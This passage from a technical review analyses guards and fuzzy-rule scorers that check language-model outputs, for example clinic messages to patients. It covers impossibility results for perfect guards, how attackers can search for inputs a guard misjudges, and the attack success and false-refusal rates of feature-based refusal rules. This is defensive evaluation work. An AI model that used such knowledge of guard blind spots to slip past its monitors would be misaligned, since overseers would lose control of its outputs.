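Kumar and colleagues, whose company sells one of the guards they tested, propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis that letting fewer harmful outputs through always makes a system less useful, because the guard removes good content, raises more false alarms or adds delay. This describes what happens when a clinic lowers a given scorer's threshold, but it is less convincing when the clinic replaces one scorer with another. Anthropic's newest system had fewer known vulnerabilities, refused less often and cost less to run than the previous generation, although attackers tested the two under somewhat different conditions.

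*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on guards. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that always finishes with a verdict, "block" or "pass". A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a language model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

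For a model that can produce every text, a perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text violates the policy. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and a perfect guard is itself such an algorithm because it gives the right verdict on every text. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy against programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable because no algorithm can predict this for every program. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and obtain a perfect guard.

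A guard can still be wrong only rarely, even if it misjudges infinitely many texts, because those texts can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes only the permitted texts on a long finite list of likely outputs. They also show that no general method can construct these guards for an undecidable policy.

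The theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because a finite set of texts is always decidable. The clinic's drafts have such a limit, so a perfect guard for them exists in principle, but this does not show how to build it or how much computation it would need.

A low average error offers little protection against someone searching for inputs the guard misjudges. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success causes at least 500 units of harm, the expected harm is at least 0.05 units per use, however well the guard handles ordinary traffic.

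The theorem applies to every guard that a computer can run, including fuzzy rules and learned classifiers. Guards can guarantee more about actions than about texts. If the clinic's assistant could cancel prescriptions, and every cancellation had to pass through a guard able to stop it, the guard could block all of them without error. But a guard can only predict whether a sentence will lead a patient to stop taking a medicine.

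## Fuzzy scorers built for language-model outputs, and their results

Published tests of learned guards compare as many as 19 of them on the same texts, but there is no similar comparison of fuzzy scorers for language-model outputs. Designers have mostly tested these scorers one at a time, each on a different task, and few report how much the fuzzy rules contribute on their own. Allo-Self-RAG is the best documented of the systems described here.

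### How Allo-Self-RAG chooses an answer

The system builds on Self-RAG, a version of the language model Llama 2 trained to rate retrieved passages while answering from them. The three internal signals are Self-RAG's ratings of relevance, support and utility, which it computes as probabilities while drafting a candidate answer from the passage. External relevance comes from a small separate model that processes the question and the passage together.

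The original Self-RAG combines the three internal signals in a weighted sum with fixed weights. Hosseini and Eftekhari object that a sum lets high values on some signals hide a fatal weakness in another. With equal weights, a passage with relevance 1, utility 1 and no support scores 0.67. Under their nine Mamdani rules, high relevance and utility would make the passage "good", but the lack of support would make it "poor" at the same strength, cutting the score by about half.

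The system outputs the top passage's answer directly only if that passage scores clearly higher than the second and their answers agree. Otherwise, the language model writes a new answer, with both scores in its prompt. The choice depends on the gap between the scores, not on their level. If the top two passages score 0.30 and 0.10 and their answers agree, the system outputs that answer, although both passages are poor. If both score 0.84 and their answers agree, the model writes a new answer even though there is no disagreement to resolve. A clinic would want a person to see the first case, so it would have to add a threshold on the score itself.

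### Tuning 34 numbers on 600 questions

Each of the four signals has three terms, and each term has one number for its position and one for its shape, which makes 24 numbers. The score's five terms, from "poor" to "excellent", add another ten. Hosseini and Eftekhari tuned all 34 on 600 questions, 150 from each of the four collections they later tested on, and left those questions out of the final tests.

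They used simulated annealing, a search that changes the numbers at random. It keeps every change that improves accuracy and, to avoid getting stuck, some that reduce it. It keeps a change that lowers accuracy by *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*). The temperature *T* starts at 1 and falls by 10% at each step, and the search stops once *T* drops below 0.001.

In the published pseudocode, that takes 66 steps, each of which tries one new setting. That is very few attempts for tuning 34 numbers. For the first 22 steps, the search would also accept a one-point drop in accuracy more than 90% of the time, so its path is almost random. A longer search might find better curves, so the results may understate what the nine rules can do. The chosen setting could also have scored well by chance, because an accuracy of 65% on 600 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

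### Case C1 and the weighted sum

Hosseini and Eftekhari work through three passages.

| Case | Internal relevance | Support | Utility | External relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| C3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

C1 is the passage, mentioned earlier, that the language model rates well and the external model does not. Four rules fire:

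- If internal relevance is high and support is high, the passage is good (strength 1).
- If support is high and utility is medium, the passage is good (0.40).
- If utility is low, the passage is marginal (0.25).
- If external relevance is low, the passage is poor (1).

The second rule adds nothing to the first. "Good" and "poor" both apply fully, so the centroid depends on the positions and widths of those two output sets, which the tuning determined. A reader of the rules alone could tell that the score would fall between poor and good, but not that it would be 0.33.

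With the weights that the paper gives as an example for Self-RAG (0.3 for relevance, 0.4 for utility and 0.3 for support), C1 would score 0.69. The sum misses the problem because it does not include external relevance. Hosseini and Eftekhari go further and write of C3 that simple additive scoring would have difficulty reproducing such behaviour. Yet this sum reproduces all three scores to two decimal places:

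0.372 × utility + 0.704 × external relevance − 0.09.

A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three scores, so fitting these three is no reason to recommend it. But because it fits them, these cases cannot show that a weighted sum would fail.

### A good passage that no rule covers

The most awkward combination that no rule covers is medium internal relevance with the other three signals high. The table shows what happens when each of those three signals drops to medium in turn.

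| Internal relevance | Support | Utility | External relevance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | High | High | High | None |
| Medium | High | Medium | High | Good |
| Medium | Medium | High | High | Fair |
| Medium | High | High | Medium | Fair |

The best of the four passages is the only one without a score. If the software returned the middle of the scale by default, a passage with medium utility would rank above an otherwise identical one with high utility. Overlapping curves often prevent this. A designer can fix the problem by adding one rule, but first has to notice the gap. A computer can find it in a fraction of a second by listing all 81 combinations and checking each against the rules.

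### Accuracy on four tests

Hosseini and Eftekhari compared their system with Self-RAG's weighted sum on four public datasets. PopQA has questions about rarely mentioned people and things, ARC-Challenge (ARC below) has school science questions, PubHealth has public-health claims to verify, and TriviaQA has general trivia questions. The last column gives the standard error of a single accuracy, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions.

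| Test | Questions | Weighted sum | Allo-Self-RAG | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 1,249 | 55.16% | 56.61% | +1.45 | 1.4 |
| ARC | 1,022 | 65.95% | 66.98% | +1.03 | 1.5 |
| PubHealth | Not stated | 66.50% | 67.51% | +1.01 | – |
| TriviaQA | 2,850 | 70.24% | 68.83% | −1.41 | 0.9 |

The gain on ARC is 10 or 11 questions, which is smaller than the standard error. Each figure is an average of five runs, which reduces chance variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of questions.

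Both systems answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Its standard error depends on how many questions only one system answered correctly. If that happened on 10% of questions, the standard error would be about 1.0 point on ARC, 0.9 on PopQA and 0.6 on TriviaQA. The gains would then be 1.0 standard errors on ARC and 1.6 on PopQA, and the loss on TriviaQA would be 2.4. The paper does not report the actual percentage, but on this assumption the loss has the strongest statistical support of the three results. Across the three tests of known size, Allo-Self-RAG answered about 12 fewer questions correctly than the weighted sum. The abstract includes the three gains and the statement that the system "consistently outperforms" Self-RAG, but omits TriviaQA.

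PubHealth is the closest of the four to the clinic's work. It also shows why retrieved passages need scoring, since giving them unfiltered to the language model Alpaca lowered its accuracy on these claims from 49.3% to 39.7%. Allo-Self-RAG reached 67.5%, but Self-RAG had already achieved most of that improvement. A clinic would also need to know which errors remained, since endorsing a false claim about a medicine can do more harm than doubting a true one.

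### Where the gain comes from

Hosseini and Eftekhari ran ablations on two of the tests, removing three parts of the system one at a time and measuring the change.

| Version | ARC | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Self-RAG) | 65.95% | 70.24% |
| Full Allo-Self-RAG | 66.98% | 68.83% |
| Without the second synthesis | 66.63% | 67.14% |
| Without tuning | 66.46% | 63.86% |
| Without the external signal | 65.36% | 63.47% |

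The first and last rows are the closest to a direct comparison of a weighted sum and fuzzy rules, because both versions use only the three internal signals. The fuzzy version is 0.6 points worse on ARC and 6.8 points worse on TriviaQA, even though it can also use the second synthesis. The full system's gain on ARC may therefore come from the external signal, which the weighted sum did not use, rather than from the fuzzy logic.

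The comparison may be unfair to the fuzzy rules. Two of the nine rules use external relevance, and the paper does not report whether the curves were retuned after that signal was removed. Curves tuned for four signals may work poorly with three.

The system does worse on TriviaQA, and removing the external signal, along with the rule about low external relevance, lowered accuracy there by another 5.4 points, so the signal evidently helps more than it hurts. Hosseini and Eftekhari suggest that the rule causes the shortfall by rejecting some useful passages. It may reject some, but most of the shortfall probably has another cause.

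Tuning the curves matters a great deal on one test and little on the other. With hand-set curves, the system was half a point better than the weighted sum on ARC and 6.4 points worse on TriviaQA. The clinic's curves are also hand-set, and these results give no reason to assume that sensible-looking curves are good enough without testing them on labelled drafts.

The study did not compare its rules with a model fitted to the same four signals, so it is unknown whether the rules use those signals better than a simple formula would. Logistic regression, which applies σ to a weighted sum as the simplest learned scorers do, would have needed five fitted numbers instead of 34 and could have been trained on the 600 tuning questions.

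The language model's age and size also limit what a clinic can infer. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and this version has only 7 billion parameters. A current model would answer more questions correctly without help, and its ratings of its own evidence might be better or worse calibrated.

### Fact-checking and customer messages

An adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, or ANFIS, is a Takagi-Sugeno system in which a training algorithm fits the curves and conclusions to examples. It is therefore a rule base trained like a learned classifier. In *A Hybrid Framework Integrating LLM and ANFIS for Explainable Fact-Checking*, Bangerter, Fenza and colleagues (2024) joined an ANFIS to a language model that judges claims. The language model sees a few worked examples, gathers evidence, and produces a verdict with reasons. The system also considers how trustworthy and relevant the evidence is.

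Separating trustworthiness from relevance would help the clinic, because its *u* counts an out-of-date record entry as full support. Bangerter and colleagues tested their system on the public claim collections FEVER, SciFact and ClimateFEVER. They report "better outcomes" in their abstract but give no figure there.

Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand (2026), in *Fuzzy logic in large language models*, describe a customer-service system that handles SMS requests and uses fuzzy inference to coordinate several language-model agents. Separate agents detect, validate and revise doubtful replies. The design resembles the clinic's second check with a repair step added. Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand say the system identifies and revises low-confidence replies, but they give no rate of misses or false alarms.

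Designers should run the fuzzy arithmetic in ordinary code, which takes microseconds and returns the same score every time, rather than leave it to a language model. Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand also cover a test in which six language models had to carry out the steps of an older fuzzy inference system. Only one complied fully, and the failures fell into seven patterns.

### Offshore safety with 245 rules

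*Grounded expert systems for offshore safety* (Ren, Jenkinson and Tobora, 2026) describes an expert system that uses 245 fuzzy rules to assess a physical risk on an offshore installation, whereas the rules in the systems above help judge what a language model has written. The expert system's output is deterministic. A retrieval step then finds the rules that fired, and a language model uses them to write an explanation of the result.

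Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand credit this design with eliminating hallucination from the decision, which is true by construction because the language model takes no part in making it. The explanation can still misstate a rule or leave out one that mattered, and this could mislead an engineer who acts on it. A simple program could catch some of these errors by comparing the rules named in the explanation with the rules that fired. Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand report no accuracy figure for either the risk levels or the explanations.

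A complete rule base for three signals with seven, seven and five terms needs 245 rules, and experts have to write them all and keep them current. Ren (2026), in *A skill-enhanced retrieval-augmented generation expert system framework for offshore accident analysis*, lists this labour and the failure to learn from operating experience as weaknesses of traditional expert systems. Ren proposes storing the fuzzy rules in a versioned module and letting new experience change their weights only after an expert approves. A clinic could copy both features. If a draft later turned out to have harmed a patient, the version number would show which rules had scored it.

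### Screening papers for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet stated criteria, so missing an eligible paper is a serious error. In *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025) use fuzzy rules to find evidence that a paper is eligible. Their pipeline splits each paper into chunks of three to five sentences and computes two signals for each chunk. The first is the chunk's similarity to the text of an inclusion criterion minus its similarity to the matching exclusion text. The second is the margin between the best-matching criterion and the next best.

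Nine Mamdani rules cover every combination of the three terms for similarity and the three for margin. High similarity always leads to "accept", so the margin affects the conclusion only when similarity is medium or low. A language model then reviews the selected chunks and gives reasons. If it finds the evidence insufficient, the pipeline lowers the chunk's score or flags the chunk as uncertain instead of discarding it.

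Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested the pipeline on 16 papers that experts had judged eligible. The table shows how many of the 16 each method recognised.

| Criterion | Fuzzy | Statistical | All-or-nothing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Intervention | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Outcome | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Study approach | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| All four | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The fuzzy version recognised 83% of the criteria on average, against 62.5% for the statistical version and 58% for the all-or-nothing rules. With 16 papers, the uncertainty is large. For the population criterion, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 93% for the fuzzy version and from 33% to 77% for the statistical one. If a paper had to meet all four criteria to be included, even the fuzzy version would wrongly exclude half of the eligible papers.

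The test also contained no ineligible papers, so it could not measure false alarms. A program that accepted everything would have scored 16 in every row. The fuzzy version may simply have been more lenient than the others, and the paper does not explain how the two baselines set their thresholds.

The pipeline may be too lenient because of how it combines chunks. If the chunks score *s*₁, *s*₂, …, the paper's score for a criterion is 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, so weak evidence accumulates. Five chunks that each score 0.45 give the paper 0.95. The papers have about 200 chunks each, and 200 chunks that each score only 0.02 would give a paper 0.98. The pipeline can reduce the problem by restricting the calculation to the best chunks, but a long ineligible paper would still have many chances to collect a few moderate scores. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar acknowledge that they need a test with both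 eligible and ineligible papers.

Three reviewers who tried the system took under a minute per paper, compared with about 20 minutes by hand. The time saved is worthwhile only if the system misses few papers, or if someone finds the missed ones another way.

### Crisp rules for three levels of uncertainty

A pipeline can also have readable rules without fuzzy sets. In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Atf and Lewis (2025) sort each output into low, medium or high uncertainty and attach one action and a fixed one-sentence explanation to each level. At low uncertainty, the system gives the full answer with a disclaimer. At medium uncertainty, it gives a partial answer and points to an authoritative source. At high uncertainty, it warns the user and refers them to an expert. The rules take up a few lines of Prolog, a logic programming language,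 and need no membership curves or defuzzification method.

The hard part is assigning the level. The tested version does this by looking for words that suggest hedging or negation in the model's answer. In a test on 20 invented prompts, half clinical and half legal, every output received an action, as the design guarantees by giving each level one. However, the level was right for only 10 prompts. A program that always answered "medium" would have been right for eight.

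Keywords can give the wrong uncertainty level. One answer containing the words "may not be reliable in this case" received a medium level, although Atf and Lewis had designed the prompt to have low uncertainty. Keywords also miss errors that a language model states without hedging. If the clinic had used this method, a confident reply telling an asthma patient to wait two days would have gone out with a disclaimer.

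Atf and Lewis also compared prompts about men and women. The system issued a warning for 25% of the prompts about men and none of those about women. When they replaced the patients' details with "unknown", the reported share for men also fell to zero, which closed the gap. Closing it by removing warnings is a doubtful improvement in a safety system, and with so few prompts the original gap could be chance.

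Better rules would not have helped much here, because they can only act on the level they receive. A fuzzy version could soften the boundary between medium and high, where most of the errors occurred, but it could not recover information that the keywords did not capture.

### A review of 70 studies

Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand searched for work that combines fuzzy logic with language models and selected 70 studies published between November 2022 and June 2026. Fuzzy rules were the most common approach, used in 40 of the studies. Allo-Self-RAG is not among the 70.

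Of the 70 studies, 23 did not compare their method with another. Another 36 used an unmodified language model as a baseline, which shows whether the added components help as a whole but not whether the fuzzy logic does. Only two compared fuzzy logic with a probabilistic method. Forty-two studies (60%) used only data that their own authors had assembled, so their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

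These counts are approximate. The review lists the screening study by Mortezaagha and Rahgozar as having no baseline, although the study has two, and also lists one of the two probabilistic comparisons under "none". It puts the ANFIS fact-checker in the same group. If that is correct, it is unclear what the fact-checker's better outcomes were compared with. Probabilistic comparisons would still be rare if a few studies were reclassified.

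The review reports that fuzzy methods improve accuracy by 1.5% to 3%. It does not specify which studies produced this range or whether the figures are percentage points. Allo-Self-RAG's largest gain, 1.45 points, is just below that range. Since studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, the typical gain in practice could be smaller.

The review also reports a substantial reduction in hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) but gives no combined figure. According to the review, 19 studies used fuzzy verification to reduce them. At least three of these concern forecasting from time series (values recorded over time), where a forecast can be inaccurate but "hallucination" has no clear meaning. At most 16 of the studies, therefore, tested whether fuzzy rules catch false statements in text.

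According to the review, rule explosion was a real problem in eight studies and a manageable one in 25. Five more avoided it by using type-2 fuzzy sets, in which the degree of membership is uncertain. One of these systems kept its accuracy with far fewer rules.

According to the review, adding fuzzy layers takes 24.1 billion operations, 10 megabytes of memory and 3.55 milliseconds. All three figures come from one study, which classified the sentiment of fake social-media posts. Fuzzy rules alone could hardly need so many operations, so the figure probably includes the text model they were attached to. A text model with 100 million parameters uses about 200 million operations per token, so it could process about 120 tokens with 24.1 billion operations. The clinic's four rules need a few dozen operations per draft. Almost all of the clinic's computation goes to splitting the draft into claims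 and looking for each one in the patient's record.

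## How much a person can understand of each scorer

Supporters of fuzzy scorers often give interpretability as their main reason. Hosseini and Eftekhari, for example, prefer rules in words to "opaque fitted coefficients". To test that claim, a clinic has to say what a person should be able to do with the scorer. Four abilities matter:

1. Predict the score of a draft by hand.
2. Trace one decision to its causes.
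3. Check the whole scorer against a policy, such as "a person must see every draft with a consequence of 8 or more".
4. Change the scorer and foresee the effect.

Researchers can measure some aspects of a person's understanding of a scorer. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes research on simulatability, a user's ability to predict a model's output for a given input, and on "what if" explainability, the ability to predict how a change in the input changes the output.

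### Three scorers on the four tests

With the product as "and", the clinic's four rules reduce to a short formula. If *a* is the degree of "high consequence" and *b* the degree of "high unsupported share", multiplying out the rules gives

score = 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*ab*.

For the draft with *h* = 5 and three of ten claims unsupported, *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.5, so the score is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.0375 = 0.5875. A person can predict this score with a calculator. They can also trace the decision from the terms of the sum, since consequence contributes 0.3, unsupported claims 0.15 and their combination only 0.0375.

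Suppose a team fits a logistic regression to labelled drafts and gets σ(0.5*h* + 4*u* − 5). For the same draft, the sum is 2.5 + 1.2 − 5 = −1.3, and the score is 0.21. This score is no harder to calculate or trace than the fuzzy one. With either scorer, a reviewer can also look at the three unsupported claims behind the score.

Nobody can work through a fine-tuned guard model's billions of multiplications by hand. A reviewer can delete a sentence from the draft being scored and run the model again to see whether that sentence affected the score, but this doesn't show why it did.

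The clinic can check the fuzzy rules as a whole by listing every route. For drafts with ten claims, the entire scorer fits in five rows. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) similarly proposes rewriting fuzzy classifiers as ordinary all-or-nothing rules with identical decision boundaries, so that people who don't know fuzzy logic can read them.

| Unsupported claims | Released if *h* is below | Sent to a clinician if *h* is at least |
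|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4.5 | Never |
| 2 | 3.65 | Never |
| 3 | 2.89 | 5.56 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 4.74 |
| 5 or more | Never released | 4.0 |

A doctor can object to any row of this table without knowing what a membership function is. The table also shows that the scorer breaks the policy about consequences of 8 or more. The logistic regression would satisfy that policy with a clinician threshold of 0.26, because a draft with *h* = 8 and *u* = 0 scores 0.27 and raising either signal raises the score. The clinic can check the guard model only by testing examples. If it tested 3,000 drafts that the policy covers and found no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

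The effect of changing a rule is also easy to predict. Raising the conclusion for high consequence and low unsupported share from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 × *a*(1 − *b*) to the score, so no score falls and none rises by more than 0.1. An engineer can edit a regression weight just as easily, but the edited model no longer fits the data, and refitting it may change every weight. Retraining a guard can change its verdict on any text, so the clinic would have to repeat all its tests.

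A person can therefore understand the rules and the regression about equally well, and both far better than the guard. Both are easy to understand because each uses two signals and a few numbers. The use of fuzzy sets contributes little to this.

### The argument for fuzzy rules

The general argument for the interpretability of fuzzy rules runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts can state what they know as if-then rules in ordinary words.
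2. Other people can read those rules.
3. The words mean to the system what they mean to the reader.
4. A reader can anticipate the score from the rules.
5. Therefore, someone who has read the rules understands the scorer.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls rule-based models clearly transparent but warns that rules with many conditions become hard to interpret. It adds that fuzzy rules can cover more cases than classical ones, which may keep the list of rules shorter.

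Hüllermeier's *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) has a section called "The myth of interpretability". The paper reproduces eight rules that a textile expert wrote to predict how strongly polyester takes up dye from the dye's concentration, the temperature and the time. Hüllermeier thinks such small models are understandable, above all to the expert who wrote them. He objects to extending that claim to rule bases that an algorithm extracts from data, where the person uses the model rather than writing it. He finds these rule bases no more interpretable than other models, and often less.

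Even hand-written rules end up with users who did not write them. A doctor who joins a clinic two years after its rules were written would have missed the discussion about where "high consequence" begins and would have to learn it from the membership curves.

### How many rules a person can read

*Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019) cites three conditions for interpretability from a 2001 paper by Serge Guillaume. The terms for each signal must be readable, the rules must be few, and the rule set must be incomplete, which in practice means leaving signals out of rules where they matter little. The third condition conflicts with safety because incomplete rule sets can leave gaps, as happened with Allo-Self-RAG's nine rules.

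Some interpretability research also gives a numerical limit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* reports a finding that people can readily interpret a model with no more than seven pieces of information. The clinic's four rules contain 12 terms, so whether they are within that limit depends on what counts as a piece of information.

Specialists do not simply prefer the system with the fewest rules. *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 25 practitioners at a 2017 fuzzy-systems conference. They were shown printed cards describing three designs for a system that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. A flat design used all four measurements at once, while the other two split the problem into smaller rule bases, arranged in parallel or in series. The practitioners ranked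 the three designs twice, once with two terms per measurement and once with three.

| Design | Terms | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Series | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| Series | 3 | 27 | 4 | 10 |

The parallel and series designs have the same number of rules, but the practitioners strongly preferred the parallel one. Five people even ranked the 81-rule system first. If the clinic has to combine four signals in stages, the preference for the parallel design is a mild reason to merge them in pairs instead of adding them one by one. The evidence is limited because the participants ranked cards and did not have to predict an output.

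Opinions differ in other studies as well. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll, got a "huge diversity of answers", and concluded that no single numerical index would be widely accepted. Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, built a tool that computes several published interpretability criteria and tested them in a user study. Some criteria captured features that made rule bases markedly easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected.

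Two small studies gave people tasks instead of asking for their opinions, and both used crisp rules. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine participants used a display of 20 rules to answer questions about a neural network trained on diabetes data. They finished 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average, but took longer on the one that required comparing several rules and features. In *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), people's predictions agreed with a text model's more closely when its explanations were logic rules than when they were linear weights, but the study had only three participants.

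### Why several rules fire at once

A score in a fuzzy system usually depends on more than one rule, so understanding it routinely means comparing several. All four of the clinic's rules fire for the draft with *h* = 5. The high-high rule supplies 57% of its score, and the rule for high consequence and low unsupported share supplies another 32%, so no single rule explains why the draft got a second check.

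*An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* measures how easy a rule base is to understand by the average number of rules that fire. *Fingrams* separates the readability of the rules as text from the comprehensibility of the whole system. A system with readable rules can still be hard to understand because comprehensibility also depends on how the system applies those rules.

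A designer could make the score easier to trace by letting only the best-matching rule decide. According to *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (2026), fuzzy classifiers usually work this way, and combining rules makes the result harder to interpret. But Hüllermeier points out that picking one rule loses much of the interpolation that makes fuzzy inference attractive. Without that interpolation, the clinic's score would be less smooth.

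### What tuning does to the words

Tuning a fuzzy system changes the curves that define its terms but not the wording of its rules, so a rule's meaning can change while its text stays the same. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) lists the conditions that the terms for a signal must meet for an expert to understand them. The terms should be few and clearly different from one another, but they should overlap. Each term should fit some value fully, and every value should belong noticeably to at least one term.

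Optimising for accuracy alone can violate the requirement that terms differ. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, trained ANFIS models with five rules on nine public datasets, with every signal rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured how distinct two neighbouring fuzzy sets are by

*D* = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²),

where μ is a set's centre and σ its width. Ordinary training gave average values between 0.08 and 0.16, against a target of 0.5. On the clinic's scale for *h*, a *D* of 0.1 would put two neighbouring terms at most one point apart, for example at 5 and 6, and few readers would call one "medium" and the other "high".

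Their own method alternates between reducing the prediction error and pushing neighbouring sets apart. It reached 0.5 on all nine datasets, usually with a small loss of accuracy. On the power-plant data, the share of variation the model explained fell from 94% to 92%, but on aircraft noise it fell from 56% to 43%.

However, the measure is a weak guarantee of meaning. Five centres on a scale from 0 to 1 have an average distance of at most 0.25 between neighbours, so a *D* of 0.5 must come largely from differences in width. Two sets with the same centre would count as distinct if one were much wider, but they would be hard to describe with different words. Khaled and colleagues found that with 50 rules they had to give up either coverage of the whole scale or coherent terms.

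In Allo-Self-RAG, a system built for language-model outputs, tuning stretched "low" external relevance well up the scale and shrank "medium" to a narrow band. In one worked example, an external relevance of 0.60 still counts as low to degree 0.44. By the paper's formula for that curve, every value up to about 0.52 is fully low. A reader who takes the rule "if external relevance is low, the evaluation is poor" at face value would not expect it to apply at full strength to a passage that scores 0.5.

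Hosseini and Eftekhari call this an interpretable "semantic calibration", and the stricter meaning may well suit the external model's scores. But the description of "medium" as a narrow band does not fit the published formula, which makes its base at least 0.6 wide unless the base extends past the end of the scale. An auditor would need the final curves as well as the rules.

The clinic could limit the drift by tuning only the two end points of each "high" curve and keeping "low" as one minus "high". It could also have the doctors approve the new end points, or rename a term whose curve has moved too far.

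Wording a rule in plain language helps little if a person can't understand the signal it describes. All four of Allo-Self-RAG's signals come from neural networks, so a person can trace a poor score to "utility is low" but no further. The clinic's *u* is easier to understand because it comes with a list of claims, although the program that checks those claims may itself be a language model.

### Checking rules with a Petri net

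A small rule base also allows formal checks that no one can run on a guard model. Dyoub and Lisi turn fuzzy rules into a Petri net, a diagram with a circle (a place) for each statement and a bar (a transition) for each rule. A token in a place marks its statement as true. When all of a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule can fire and put a token on its conclusion. A program follows every possible firing from a starting point and builds a graph of the states the rules can reach. A loop in the graph reveals circular reasoning, and a condition that nothing can make true reveals a missing rule.

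One example is a care robot whose patient refuses a medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. Its rules rate the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, combine these ratings into a low, medium or high risk of physical harm, and use that risk to choose an action. The rule set has 12 rules in standard form, and its graph showed no structural errors.

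The second stage compares the rules with a reference model drawn up with domain experts. This comparison revealed a serious omission. When the immediate risk was low, the original rules would have accepted a refusal of medicine even if the long-term consequences of missing it were medium or high. The experts wanted the robot to consider those consequences and try again later in such cases.

The last stage checks whether the degree of a rule's conclusion passes the experts' minimum. That degree is the smallest degree among the rule's conditions, times the rule's certainty factor. In the first test, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. With a certainty factor of 0.9, "high risk" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes the minimum of 0.7.

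In the second test, the robot should conclude "try again later" to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and report that the rules fail. Their calculation leaves out the final rule's certainty factor, which would lower the result to 0.51. The rules would fail this test for any patient, because two rules with factors of 0.8 give at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even when every condition holds fully. The fault may therefore lie in the certainty factors and not in the medical content of the rules. Exposing it is still useful, because someone reading the rules one at a time would probably miss it.

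The structural stage treats each term as either true or false, so it would not detect a score that falls when a draft gains an unsupported claim, or a threshold that the centroid cannot reach. The clinic would still need to compute scores over a grid to find these problems. The comparison with experts can reveal a missing factor only if the experts thought of it.

### Points, curves and rules over internal features

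Some alternatives to fuzzy rules are also readable. A nurse can compute a point-based score such as the Caprini score without a calculator and see where every point came from, though the score jumps when an input crosses a cut-off.

An additive model avoids the jumps. It fits one curve to each signal and adds the results, and a person can inspect each curve as a graph. The clinic's formula is nearly an additive model, with curves drawn by the doctors. Its only interaction is the term 0.1*ab, which never adds more than 0.1. The rules also let people describe interactions in words, which would matter more if an unsupported claim were harmless in one kind of message and dangerous in another.

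Other designers write readable rules about the language model's internal activations. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses tools that convert these activations into features, many of which each respond to a single concept. Each rule compares a few features with thresholds. One set of six rules uses 15 of 163,840 features in Qwen3-4B, and another uses 15 of 262,144 in Gemma-3-4B.

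If any rule triggers, the system refuses the request, and no other rule can override the refusal. Averaging the rules' scores would weaken a veto, and the blended score would be difficult to trace. For each refusal, the system logs the rule, its threshold, the evidence, the step and the policy version. In the deployed runs, these logs listed a rule for every refusal and none for the released replies.

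An operator can test each rule before enforcing it. A single run with enforcement switched off records how strongly every feature responded, and the operator can use that record to work out what any combination of rules would have let through. The cybercrime rule alone, applied to Qwen3-4B, cut successful attacks in its category from 46.5% to 1.0%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.7%.

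A log entry correctly identifies the rule that triggered a refusal, but the rule's name can give a reviewer a poor idea of what the request was about. In Gemma-3-4B, the rules for cybercrime and misinformation each fired on 9% of a set of harmless prompts. The "illegal activity" rule fired on 33% of prompts about illegal activity but on 37% of those about chemical and biological weapons.

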